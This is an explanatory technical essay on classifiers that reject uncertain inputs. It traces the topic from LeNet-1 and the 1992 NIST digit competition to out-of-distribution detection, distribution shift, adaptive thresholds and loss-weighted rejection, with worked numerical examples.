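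An ordinary confidence score mostly measures ambiguity. Take an invented program that tells 1s from 7s by the length *x* of the top bar, in an image 16 pixels wide. In the training data, the 1s have bars of up to 2 pixels and the 7s have bars of 8 to 10 pixels. Training might then produce the formula

*p*(7) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*x* − 5)</sup>).

This is the two-class case of softmax, the function most classifiers use to turn their outputs into probabilities. A 5-pixel bar gets a probability of 50%, so the program rejects it. An ordinary 9-pixel bar gets 98%. A 15-pixel streak of ink gets 99.995%, although no 7 in the training data looked like that. Confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the classes, so it is highest at the extremes, where there were no training data.

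A blank image has no bar, so the program classifies it as a 1 with 99.3% confidence. The formula doesn't use the upright stroke because both digits have one.

LeNet-1 had some protection against images that weren't digits, because all ten of its outputs could be low at once, and its first threshold would then reject the image. But every training image was labelled as a digit, so training never pushed all ten outputs down together, and whether a non-digit such as a paw print would produce ten low outputs was largely a matter of luck.

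### How digit readers handled unfamiliar images

Le Cun and colleagues printed several odd-looking digits that LeNet-1 classified correctly, although they were "quite unlike anything in the training set". They do not report whether the rejection thresholds would have accepted these digits. The correct classifications are good evidence that the network could generalise, and a rule that rejected everything unusual would have rejected them. But a network that can recognise unusually shaped digits may also classify non-digits as digits.

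Vasconcelos measured how often this happened in a simpler network, which he trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from British postcodes. He tested it on 2,000 other digits and on 7,800 handwritten letters, and it should have rejected every letter. The network answered only if its highest output exceeded the others by a set margin, much like the third condition in LeNet-1's rule. The selective risks in the table are calculated from his published rates.

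| Required lead | Digits rejected | Selective risk on digits | Letters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 5.3% | 5.6% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 5.7% | 25% |
| 0.45 | 16.6% | 3.1% | 46% |
| 0.65 | 25.4% | 2.3% | 64% |

The network rejected letters more often than digits at every setting above zero, so its confidence carried some information about unfamiliar images, but it was still a poor safeguard. With a required lead of 0.45, the selective risk on digits was 3.1%, but the network classified 54% of the letters as digits. If one image in ten were a letter, the selective risk over all images would be about 9.6%, about three times the risk for digits alone.

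This is a hard test because some letters look like digits. With a required lead of 0.25, the network classified 288 of 300 Os as 0 and 261 of 300 Zs as 2. But it accepted about 75% of all letters at that setting, and the rate would still be at least 69% without the five letters it most often confused with a particular digit (O, I, S, X and Z).

Better networks reduce the problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports results for a later version of LeNet, trained on the MNIST digits, with a test error of 0.5%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of digits, the network also accepted 37% of handwritten letters, 12% of pictures of clothing and almost no random noise. Vasconcelos's network had accepted 83% of letters at a similar rejection rate for digits. The letters came from different collections,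 so the comparison is rough, but the newer network was probably much better at rejecting them.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Vasconcelos also trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane and then tested it on a grid covering the whole area. Even with a required lead of 0.65, the network rejected only points between the clusters and confidently assigned all the others to one class or the other, out to the edges of the grid. The training data only required it to separate the two classes, so it learned no boundary around them.

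Some networks cannot draw a closed boundary around a class. It takes at least three straight lines to enclose part of a plane, and *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?* (Gori and Scarselli, 1998) proved a similar result for standard layered networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs. If such a network has no more hidden units than inputs, its class regions are always open. Vasconcelos's digit network had 80 hidden units for 384 pixels, so training could not have closed its regions.

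With more hidden units, the regions can close, but Gori and Scarselli proved that checking whether they are closed is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network. They concluded that these networks were "definitely not adequate" for tasks that need reliable rejection.

Hein and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input. Take an image *x* and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. The result eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on each output changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the fastest-rising one, *f*<sub>*k*</sub>, grows without limit.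 Its softmax confidence therefore approaches certainty:

e<sup>*f*<sub>*k*</sub>(α*x*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*r*</sub> e<sup>*f*<sub>*r*</sub>(α*x*)</sup> → 1 as α → ∞.

This happens in almost every direction, unless two classes have outputs with exactly the same slopes. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because confidence on some inputs will exceed any threshold below 100%. Temperature scaling, which divides all the outputs by a constant, only increases the α needed to exceed the threshold.

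The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, which can't be scaled to infinity because pixel brightness is limited. But this limit gave the digit network little protection. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of only 1.5. When they cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 98.7% of the images.

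LeNet-1's units level off, so the theorem does not cover it either. In small experiments with sigmoid units, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern but fewer high-confidence mistakes far from the data (*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

### Training with rubbish

If the problem is that the network trains only on digits, an obvious remedy is to add other images and teach it to reject them. Vasconcelos reports that Linden and Kindermann proposed this in 1989, the year of LeNet-1, after finding that networks could classify random patterns with high confidence. Bromley and Denker, two of the Bell Labs researchers, applied the idea to digits in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (1993).

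It isn't always clear what counts as rubbish. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a 4 that software has cut in two. Its right half looks like a 1, and the right half of an 8 looks like a 3. People find it hard to label such pieces consistently as digits or non-characters. One of the paper's solutions is to train the system on whole strings of characters, so that nobody has to label the pieces.

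In Vasconcelos's experiments, adding random images to the training set had mixed results. With a required lead of 0.35, the network rejected 48% of letters, up from 32%, but it also rejected 16.2% of digits, up from 11.9%. The original network could reject 46% of letters while rejecting 16.6% of digits, so almost all of this gain came from rejecting more of both. At the best settings, training with random images increased the share of letters rejected by about seven percentage points for the same number of rejected digits.

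Hein and colleagues used noise more effectively by training the network to spread its confidence evenly over the ten digits, on noise images and on the nearby images where it was most confident. Its average confidence on noise fell from 46% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. At the threshold that accepted 95% of digits, it accepted 0.3% of clothing pictures, down from 12%, but 31% of letters, down from only 37%. Training on noise evidently helped the network reject images that look nothing like digits, but helped much less with images made of similar pen strokes.

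Training examples can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, calculates that there are more than 10<sup>1888</sup> different greyscale images of the size used in MNIST. In a toy problem with three-pixel images, adding a "null" class and training it on noise shrank the other two classes to small regions around their true members. For digits, Roos used noise along with averages of two digits and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99%.

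The position of the examples also matters. In a plane with two classes, Vernekar and colleagues placed training outliers all around each class. A network trained to have low confidence on these outliers still had high confidence further out. Adding a separate reject class worked much better, because its output can rise fastest far from the data, though this isn't guaranteed. The outliers must also surround the classes, but those generated by a second network covered only part of the boundary, even in two dimensions.

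### Measuring familiarity separately

Instead of relying on the classifier's confidence, a system can check how close an input is to the training data. One old type of classifier, the radial basis function network, does this automatically. Each of its units compares the input *x* with a stored example *x*<sub>*l*</sub> and responds with strength

e<sup>−γ‖*x* − *x*<sub>*l*</sub>‖²</sup>,

where γ sets how quickly the response fades with distance. Far from every stored example, all the responses are close to zero, so each of the ten digits gets a probability of about 10% and the system rejects. Hein and colleagues proved that this always happens at a sufficient distance, so overconfidence far from the data is not inevitable in a learned classifier.

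Vasconcelos instead added a "guard unit" for each class to an ordinary network. Each unit stores a composite of its class's training images and blocks any input that differs too much from it. The network can then generalise when choosing between digits, while the guard units determine whether the input is a digit at all.

The weakness of these methods is their measure of distance. An ordinary 7 drawn a few pixels to the left can be further from the stored 7s, pixel by pixel, than a different digit drawn in the usual place. Designers can instead measure distance between a network's internal features, which change less when a digit moves. But if the classifier learned those features, the sceptics' objection applies again. In the example of the 1s and 7s, a blank image has the same bar length as a 1 without a bar, so the distance between them on that feature would be zero.

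Density models estimate how common each kind of image is, so a system can reject rare ones. These models are trained separately from the classifier, but Hein and colleagues cite findings that they can give high densities to images outside the classes they are meant to model. A system can also reject inputs on which an ensemble of networks disagrees. This helps only if the networks make different mistakes, and networks trained on the same data may assign an unfamiliar image to the same class. Hein and colleagues consider ensembles useful for correcting confidence on familiar inputs but unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar ones.

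### Images altered to cause errors

People can also alter an image slightly on purpose so that a network misreads it. Classifiers that withstand this are hard to build, so many researchers have tried to detect and reject the altered images instead. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting them is not much easier.

Suppose a system reads an ordinary image correctly and, if someone changes the image by up to ε, either still reads it correctly or rejects it. One can turn this system into a classifier that always answers and withstands changes of up to ε/2. When the system accepts an image, the classifier gives the same answer. When the system rejects an image, the classifier finds an accepted image within ε/2 and gives the system's answer for that image. Such an image exists because the system accepts the original, which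 is at most ε/2 away. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system's answer for it must be correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it gives a way to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. A detector that handles 90% of photographs correctly under changes of a certain size implies a classifier that does the same under changes half as large. In one of Tramèr's examples, the best known classifier handled only about 79% correctly at that smaller size. Even a slow classifier that reached 90% would have been a breakthrough, because these classifiers seemed to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known, and later tests broke many of those detectors completely.

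The proof also works in reverse, so if computing time is ignored, the option to reject doubles the size of the change a system can withstand. The result applies to systems that judge each image separately, and rejecting an unaltered image counts as a failure. It therefore doesn't rule out methods that examine a whole batch, such as Rejectron, or systems that reject a large share of unaltered images.

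### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually has to learn from familiar ones alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They wanted a single method that would approach the best achievable performance with more training examples, regardless of which unfamiliar inputs appeared later.

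If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, provably no method can learn in general when to reject from familiar inputs alone. For example, a bare vertical stroke may be a 1 or a scratch on the envelope. The system should answer if most such strokes in live mail are 1s and reject if most are scratches. Training digits can't show which is true, because they contain no information about how common scratches are.

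In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues showed that even when unfamiliar inputs do not overlap with familiar ones, fully connected neural networks can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 10<sup>1888</sup> possible images, so this is little help in practice. They conclude that no one should expect a single detector to work everywhere, although detection is possible in more restricted settings, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

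Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. They showed that the problem can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the detector may use any rule. They also found useful cases in which it is possible. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a system that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar input. It may reject many familiar inputs at first, but it rejects fewer as the examples fill in the space. If the familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

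This is similar to answering only where all the surviving rules agree, and it also assumes something, namely that the designer knows τ. Garov and Chaudhuri think that detectors may work reasonably well in practice partly because real data and the usual test collections have helpful properties of this kind. Hein and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since their network rejected clothing much more reliably than letters. For a 7 missing its top bar, τ would have to be zero, because the image can be identical to a real 1.

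## Whether rejection still works when the inputs change

Even ordinary digits can cause trouble if designers set the threshold on one group's handwriting and the machine then reads another group's. Errors may be more common and confidence scores less informative. A national competition in 1992 tested this more or less by accident.

### Census workers and high-school students

Geist and Wilkinson analysed the rejection curves from this competition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the entrants one collection of handwritten characters for training and another, without the answers, as the test. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that the training characters came from forms filled in by 2,100 Census field workers, and the test characters from a similar form that 500 high-school students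 filled in as a short class exercise. Another 1,300 field workers never returned their forms, so those who did were probably the more careful ones.

LeCun and colleagues recalled that many entrants had misread less than 1% of the digits they held back from the training collection, and were distressed to do much worse on the test digits, which students had written. The best system misread 1.6% of the students' digits, the next best misread 3.2%, and about half misread more than 5%.

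An entrant aiming for 1% error could therefore have concluded from the held-back digits that it didn't need to reject anything. One of AT&T's entries, a five-layer network similar in design to LeNet-1 and trained on 156,000 of the census workers' digits, misread 3.7% of the students' digits. The fitted curve implies that it would have had to reject about 8% of them to reach 1% error.

The table gives the error rate among answered digits for four of the systems.

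| System | No rejection | 10% rejected | 20% rejected | 30% rejected | 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, five-layer network | 3.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| AEG | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AT&T, commercial hybrid | 4.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Adaptive Solutions | 8.9% | 6.4% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

Rejection still helped a great deal on the new handwriting, at least at low rejection rates. But raising the AEG system's rejection rate from 20% to 50% did not lower its error rate. At 50%, it still misread more than 90 of the roughly 29,000 digits it was most confident about. The commercial hybrid stopped improving at a rejection rate of 10%.

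The most accurate system, from the company OCR Systems, had the least useful confidence score. Its fitted error rate was still about 1.5% after it rejected 10% of the digits. The AT&T network had more than twice the raw error rate, but half as many errors remained after it rejected the same share of digits.

These results make rejection look more effective than it would be in real use. NIST ranked each system's answers to the students' test digits by confidence and removed the lowest 10%, 20% and so on. That shows how well the confidence scores sorted those digits. But a designer with only the census workers' digits would have had to set a threshold in advance, without knowing how many of the students' digits would fall below it.

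### Harder digits and the wrong training data

After the competition, NIST trained one simple classifier on each collection in turn and tested it on both. The classifier identified each digit by comparing it with stored examples from about 450 writers.

| Training digits | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

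The classifier trained on census workers made four times as many errors on the students' digits as on the census workers', an increase of 5.1 percentage points. A classifier trained on students still misread 3.8% of the students' digits, so roughly 2.1 points of the increase came from harder handwriting and the other 3.0 came from training on census workers instead of students.

Confidence scores are probably better at flagging careless handwriting, which tends to be ambiguous, than unfamiliar styles. A neatly written digit in a style missing from the training data may produce a strong output for the wrong answer. The students, for example, wrote far more sevens with a bar through the stem, as many Europeans do.

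Differences between the writers may not fully explain the result. NIST had used different programs to extract the digits from the two sets of forms. On samples of 500 forms each, the older program, used for the census workers, extracted 53,449 of a possible 65,000 digits, and the newer one extracted 58,646. The older program failed mostly on characters that touched or overlapped, so it may have left many of the hardest digits out of the training collection. The results for letters also differed from those for digits. With capitals, the classifier did worse on the group it had not trained on, whichever group that was. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore did not consider it proven that the writers had caused the difference.

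### How MNIST removed the shift

The mismatch was a problem for the Bell Labs group because their methods for matching the size of a network to the amount of data assumed that the training and test digits came from the same source. They therefore put digits from 250 of the students in a new training set and digits from another 250 in a new test set, then added census workers' digits until each set held 60,000. The result was MNIST, and the group used 10,000 of its test digits in their experiments.

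This made MNIST a fairer way to compare learning methods, but it also meant that systems were trained on both kinds of handwriting. When LeNet-1 reached 0.5% error on MNIST by rejecting 3.7% of the digits, the test writers were new but came from the same groups as the training writers. Someone who trained a system only on census workers' digits couldn't expect the same result on students' digits. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that such a mismatch can occur in real applications and advised designers to tune a system to the data it will process.

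### When some of the inputs are not digits

Even a small share of inputs of the wrong kind can undo most of the benefit of rejection. Suppose LeNet-1 still rejects 9% of digits and misclassifies 1% of the digits it accepts, but 5% of the images are now letters, stray marks or other non-digits. Suppose also that it accepts half of these non-digits, close to the 54% of letters that Vasconcelos's network accepted at one setting.

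Out of 10,000 images, 9,500 are digits and 500 are not. The system answers 8,645 of the digits, making about 86 errors, and 250 of the non-digits, where every answer is wrong. That makes about 336 errors in 8,895 answers, a selective risk of 3.8%, even though the model is unchanged and reads digits as well as before.

The result depends heavily on how many of the non-digits the rule accepts:

| Images, out of 10,000 | Rejected | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
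|---|---|---|---|
| All digits | 900 | 91 | 1.0% |
| 5% non-digits, none accepted | 1,355 | 86 | 1.0% |
| 5% non-digits, 10% of them accepted | 1,305 | 136 | 1.6% |
| 5% non-digits, 50% of them accepted | 1,105 | 336 | 3.8% |
| 5% non-digits, 91% of them accepted | 900 | 541 | 5.9% |
| 5% non-digits, all accepted | 855 | 586 | 6.4% |

In the second row, rejection works as it should. The rejection rate rises by half, which gives the operators more work, but the answers are as reliable as before. In the fifth row, the selective risk is almost six times as high, yet the system rejects exactly as many images as it did when they were all digits, and in the last row it rejects fewer.

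### A limit on how much the error can grow

There is a general limit on the damage. Let *P* be the distribution of images and their correct labels in the calibration data, and *Q* the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set *A* of such pairs:

δ = max<sub>*A*</sub> |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

With the classifier and threshold fixed, the cases that the system answers wrongly form one such set. Their probability can therefore rise by at most δ:

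*Q*(answered and wrong) ≤ *P*(answered and wrong) + δ.

Selective risk can rise by a little more, because it is a share of the answered cases only. If φ is the coverage on the calibration distribution,

*R*<sub>*Q*</sub> ≤ *R*<sub>*P*</sub> + δ/φ.

The worst possible change turns a fraction δ of all cases from correct answers into wrong ones without changing the coverage. In the example with non-digits, δ is 5% because images of that kind never occurred before. The error rate can then be at most 5.9% of all images and 6.5% of answers, compared with actual rates of 3.4% and 3.8%.

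The bound needs no assumption about the kind of change, but it is rarely useful in practice. To keep a selective risk of 1% from rising above 1.1%, δ would have to be below about 0.09%, or one image in 1,100. People usually can't measure δ that precisely for images. δ can also be large when the change is harmless. If a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter than any in the calibration set, δ is 100% and the bound allows every answer to be wrong, though the network may read the new images just as well.

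Whether a particular change is harmful therefore has to be measured.

### Questions from unfamiliar sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured how well rejection works when the inputs change, using the language model BERT. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage. They then tested it on 4,000 more SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other collections, which included trivia questions and questions about news articles.

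The model was right about 60% of the time when it had to answer every question. With an ideal confidence score, it could have answered 67% of the questions at 90% accuracy. With the highest probability it assigned to any answer as the score, it could answer only 21% at that accuracy.

The model tended to be less confident about questions from other sources, so it rejected more of them, but it was still overconfident about them compared with SQuAD questions. A single threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to the new questions, and raising it enough to reject these also rejected many correct answers to SQuAD questions.

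Kamath and colleagues considered it too cautious to reject every question that looks unfamiliar, because the model answered a good share of those questions correctly.

As in the 1989 experiment, the researchers used the test answers to find these coverages. If a developer had chosen a threshold for 90% accuracy on SQuAD alone, the model would have answered more of the mixed questions, and more than one in ten of its answers would have been wrong.

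### Photographs of things outside the categories

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) covers two kinds of change separately. In the first, the images look different but still belong to the known categories, such as blurred photographs or wild animals photographed in new places. In the second, the images show something outside those categories, so any category the classifier chooses is wrong.

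The second kind gave the worst results. The team took EVA, a classifier that labels 88.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and mixed in photographs of things it had no category for. Without rejection, about a third of its answers across both collections would be wrong. With most of the confidence scores they tried, the error rate did not fall steadily as the system rejected more. When it answered only the few photographs with the highest scores, the error rate rose almost to its level without rejection. In that range, a designer who tightened the threshold to reduce errors would have made the answers less reliable.

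Three scores avoided this. One measures the distance to the nearest training examples. The other two are margins, and the simpler is the gap between the two highest outputs, as in LeNet-1's third condition. Apart from that 1989 rule, Liang and colleagues found no earlier work that used either margin to decide which of a neural network's answers to reject.

They prefer margins partly because softmax probabilities depend on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying every output by the same positive constant doesn't change the answers or the ranking of images by margin, but it can change which images have the highest softmax probabilities.

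Liang and colleagues also tested margins on an artificial problem with four clusters of points. A margin-based rule rejected points near the class boundaries, while the softmax scores mainly rejected points near the centre of the plot. When they moved all the points a little at random, most errors still fell near a boundary and the margin still worked best. After larger movements the classes were thoroughly mixed, and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. They argue that nobody should deploy a classifier that bad anyway. They left how to set the threshold to later work.

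### Scans from another hospital

Medical images vary between hospitals for reasons unrelated to disease, such as differences in equipment, procedures and patients. Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 experiments included Camelyon17, a cancer-detection data set whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. They also tested artificial changes, including corruptions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also describes the CIFAR-10 tests.

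The selective classifiers fell further behind an ideal ranking as the changes became more severe. The ideal ranking has the same raw accuracy as the classifier, so the growing gap shows that the systems had become worse at separating mistakes from correct answers, in addition to making more mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot describe them as "over-confidently wrong" and recommend deploying them with a more robust ranking or some way of detecting the change.

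A hospital can't simply adopt a threshold that worked at another hospital. It would need labelled scans of its own to find out what error rate the threshold gives on them. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls changes in the inputs a critical but underexplored challenge for selective classification.

### Adding examples of the change

The most direct repair is to collect training data that resemble the new inputs. Kodak entered two versions of its digit reader in the 1992 competition, identical except that one was also trained on crossed sevens. The added training data reduced the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%, or nearly 400 fewer misread digits. AEG retrained its system on its own data after the competition and reduced its error rate from 3.4% to 2.9%. But Kodak had to know or guess that crossed sevens would matter.

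Kamath and colleagues tried a version of this that requires less foresight. They did not change the question-answering model, but trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether its answers were right. The second model's inputs were the lengths of the passage and answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training questions came from SQuAD and half from one other collection, which was never the one used in the test.

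At 80% accuracy, this raised coverage from 48% to 56%. Most of the gain came from simply having a second model, since one trained only on SQuAD reached 54%. At 90% accuracy, coverage rose from 21% to 29%, still less than half of the ideal 67%. Training the second model on one kind of unfamiliar question evidently helped a little with other kinds.

Running the original model 30 times with random units switched off and averaging the results worked about as well. This method needed no unfamiliar questions but took 30 times as much computation.

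### Reweighting the calibration data

If the designer has plenty of new images but no labels for them, the old calibration set may still be useful. Suppose crossed sevens are ten times as common in the new mail as in the old. Each crossed seven in the calibration set can then count ten times when the designer estimates the error rate. In general, an image *x* gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*),

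where *p* and *q* describe how common such images were before and are now. Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to correct the cutoff for its prediction sets.

Ordinary conformal methods assume exchangeable cases and do not correct for shifts in the inputs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that under shift, prediction intervals can also become too wide to inform a decision, so an engineering system would still need a way to abstain.

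Reweighting works only if the designer can estimate the weights, the correct label for a given image hasn't changed, and the old data include enough examples of whatever has become common. Suppose two of 1,000 calibration sevens are crossed, but 20% of the sevens in new mail are. Each of the two crossed sevens gets a weight of 100, and the other 998 sevens get about 0.8 each. The usual measure of effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is about 48. If the network misreads one of the two crossed sevens, the estimated error rate goes up by 10 percentage points.

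Reweighting cannot help with kinds of images that never occurred before. The calibration set contains only digits, so no choice of weights can show that the system accepts half of the non-digits.

### Moving the threshold as errors come in

Another approach is to adjust the threshold continually. After each answer, the system changes its threshold θ according to

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + γ(*e* − *r*\*),

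where *e* is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, *r*\* is the target error rate, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a 1% target, one error raises the threshold as much as 99 correct answers lower it. Adaptive conformal inference, an online version of conformal prediction, adjusts its prediction sets in much the same way.

This gives a guarantee for any sequence of inputs. If confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can never go above 1 + γ, because the system stops answering once it passes 1. Adding up the changes over *n* answers, starting from θ₁, shows that the average error rate is at most

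*r*\* + (1 + γ − θ₁)/(γ*n*).

With a target of 1%, a starting threshold of 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the limit after 10,000 answers is about 1.5%. It approaches 1% as the number of answers grows.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the system can still make many errors just after a change. In this example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would take at least 41 errors. If the confidence score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, the threshold may keep rising until the system rejects everything. It would then get no more feedback and would not answer again unless someone reset it.

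The rule also requires someone to find out quickly whether each answer was right, which is easy for a weather forecast but hard for a letter sent to the wrong town. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems built on language models, instead uses batches of labelled cases, which may arrive after each change in the inputs. It is designed to keep the selective risk below a fixed limit in every period, and it updates the model only if the update improves accuracy on the new inputs without reducing accuracy on earlier ones. If the labels arrive after a period has ended, they can't be used to prevent errors in that period.

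### Watching for trouble without labels

A system can also check how familiar each input is. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested such a check on unchanged inputs. With 1,000 calibration photographs and a certified limit of 5% error, a score based on the network's output probabilities accepted 84.8% of ordinary test photographs. Adding a measure of distance from the typical features of the predicted class reduced this to 80.6%, with no improvement in accuracy. With only 250 calibration photographs, the combined score couldn't certify the limit. The distance measure might help enough on changed inputs to justify accepting fewer ordinary ones, but the experiment did not test this.

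The rejection rate is easier to monitor because it needs no labels, and an operator can track it from hour to hour. If the digits are independent, a system that rejects an average of 900 images per batch of 10,000 will have a standard deviation of about 29 rejections. If 5% of the images are non-digits and the rule accepts half of them, rejections rise to 1,105, far outside the normal range. Any busy sorting office would detect the change within a day.

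The rejection rate would rise further if the rule rejected all the non-digits, although the answers would be as reliable as ever. If the rule accepted 91% of them, the rejection rate wouldn't change, even though the selective risk would be 5.9%. A change in the rejection rate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate is weak evidence that the answers are still reliable.

To detect that kind of failure, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted answers. If an operator checks 300 accepted images a day, a selective risk of 1% produces about three errors in the sample, and a risk of 3.8% produces about 11. If the risk were still 1%, 11 or more errors would appear on fewer than one day in a thousand. This check works for any change in the inputs, even one that leaves confidence scores and rejection rates unchanged, provided the operator sees enough of the envelope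 to recognise a mistake. But by the time the operator finds a problem, the system has already acted on the other answers.

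## Whether a low error rate limits harm

Even if a system keeps its selective risk at 1%, the harm it does depends on how serious each mistake is. A late birthday card and a late court summons each count as one error.

Let *L* be the largest loss that a wrong answer can cause, in money or some other unit, and suppose that right answers cause none. Only the cases that the system answers wrongly then add to the harm from its answers, and each adds at most *L*. With coverage φ and selective risk *R*, the expected loss per case is therefore at most

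*L* × Pr(answered and wrong) = *L* × φ × *R*.

LeNet-1 answered 91% of the handwritten digits and got 1% of those wrong. If a misread digit never costs more than $5, its errors cost less than five cents per digit on average. Rejection lowers only the probability of an error, not the loss from each error. If that loss is unknown or has no upper limit, a 1% error rate is compatible with any amount of expected harm.

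### Two systems with the same error rate

Two hypothetical systems each answer 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong. Every mistake by the first costs $1, for a total of $100. Mistakes by the second also cost $1, except that one in a thousand costs $1 million. Its average mistake costs about $1,001, so its expected total is about $100,100.

Suppose a rejection costs 20 cents in both systems. Under Chow's rule, the first system should reject a case when the chance of error is above 20%, and the second when it is above 0.02%. If the second system used the first's threshold, it would accept an answer with a 10% chance of error, taking on an expected loss of about $100 to save 20 cents.

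A test would probably not reveal the difference. There is about a 90% chance that none of the second system's 100 mistakes is expensive, in which case both systems lose exactly $100. The designers would need about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one $1 million loss.

### Rejecting by expected loss

A system can do better if it can tell which cases are dangerous. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the correct answer for input *x* is *y*, and let ℓ(*y*, *a*) be the loss from answering *a* when the truth is *y*. The expected loss of answering *a* is

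*r*(*a* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*) ℓ(*y*, *a*).

In the optimal rule that Franc and colleagues describe, the system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, but rejects the case if that loss is higher than the loss from rejecting it. Chow's rule is the special case in which every error has the same loss.

For example, suppose a missed tumour carries a loss of 100, a false alarm 1 and a rejection 0.5. If a scan has a 3% chance of showing a tumour, "clear" would be right 97% of the time but has an expected loss of 3, and "tumour" has an expected loss of 0.97. Both are higher than 0.5, so a system that minimises expected loss rejects the scan. If another scan has a 60% chance of showing a tumour, the system answers "tumour", which has a 40% chance of being wrong but an expected loss of only 0.4. A threshold on the chance of error would tend to accept the first scan and reject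 the second.

The rule needs a loss for every kind of mistake, a loss for rejection in the same units, and accurate probabilities. In this example the system may answer "clear" only if the chance of a tumour is below 0.5%, so it has to distinguish 0.4% from 0.6%, which takes a great many scans. Franc and colleagues also suggest avoiding the probability estimates by training a second model on past examples to predict the classifier's loss. That model can learn about very large losses only if the examples contain some.

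Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, tested the idea in a simulation of software agents, programs that use tools to act on other systems. Each run had 20 actions, some of them irreversible. When a gate concentrated its checks on the actions most likely to fail, 14.8% of runs included a seriously harmful failure. That fell to 5.8% when the gate ranked actions by the probability of failure times the estimated consequence, using the same amount of computation. The second gate sent nearly twice as many actions to a person for approval, and slightly more of its runs had at least one failure, serious or not. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each check works, and it scored every consequence between 0 and 1, so the largest possible loss was known from the start.

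### The reject option as "safe fail"

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected severity of outcomes when their probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, including knowledge of those probabilities. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so most misrouted letters would not be a safety matter.

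If the designers of the second invented system know that one mistake in a thousand costs $1 million, they face a known risk and can set their threshold accordingly. Otherwise, they may reduce the average loss they have measured without reducing the main danger. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that minimising average loss, the usual aim in machine learning, is therefore not always enough for safety. They add that a system that makes only a few decisions can do far worse than its expected loss suggests.

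They place the reject option among "safe fail" techniques, alongside electrical fuses and the dead man's switches on trains. The system fails at its task but stays safe, typically because a person takes over. A person needs time to do that, so for decisions made within milliseconds, they consider the only suitable fallback to be an automatic and reasonable way of stopping.

Varshney and Alemzadeh also warn against using closeness to the boundary between classes, the usual criterion, to decide which cases to reject. Where there are few training data, the boundary's position may depend entirely on assumptions built into the model, so distance from it is a poor measure of confidence, as in the example of the 1s and 7s. They recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a person. Their example, from a project to predict which IBM employees would resign, is an employee in Australia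 who has gone 17 years without a promotion, with nobody similar in the data.

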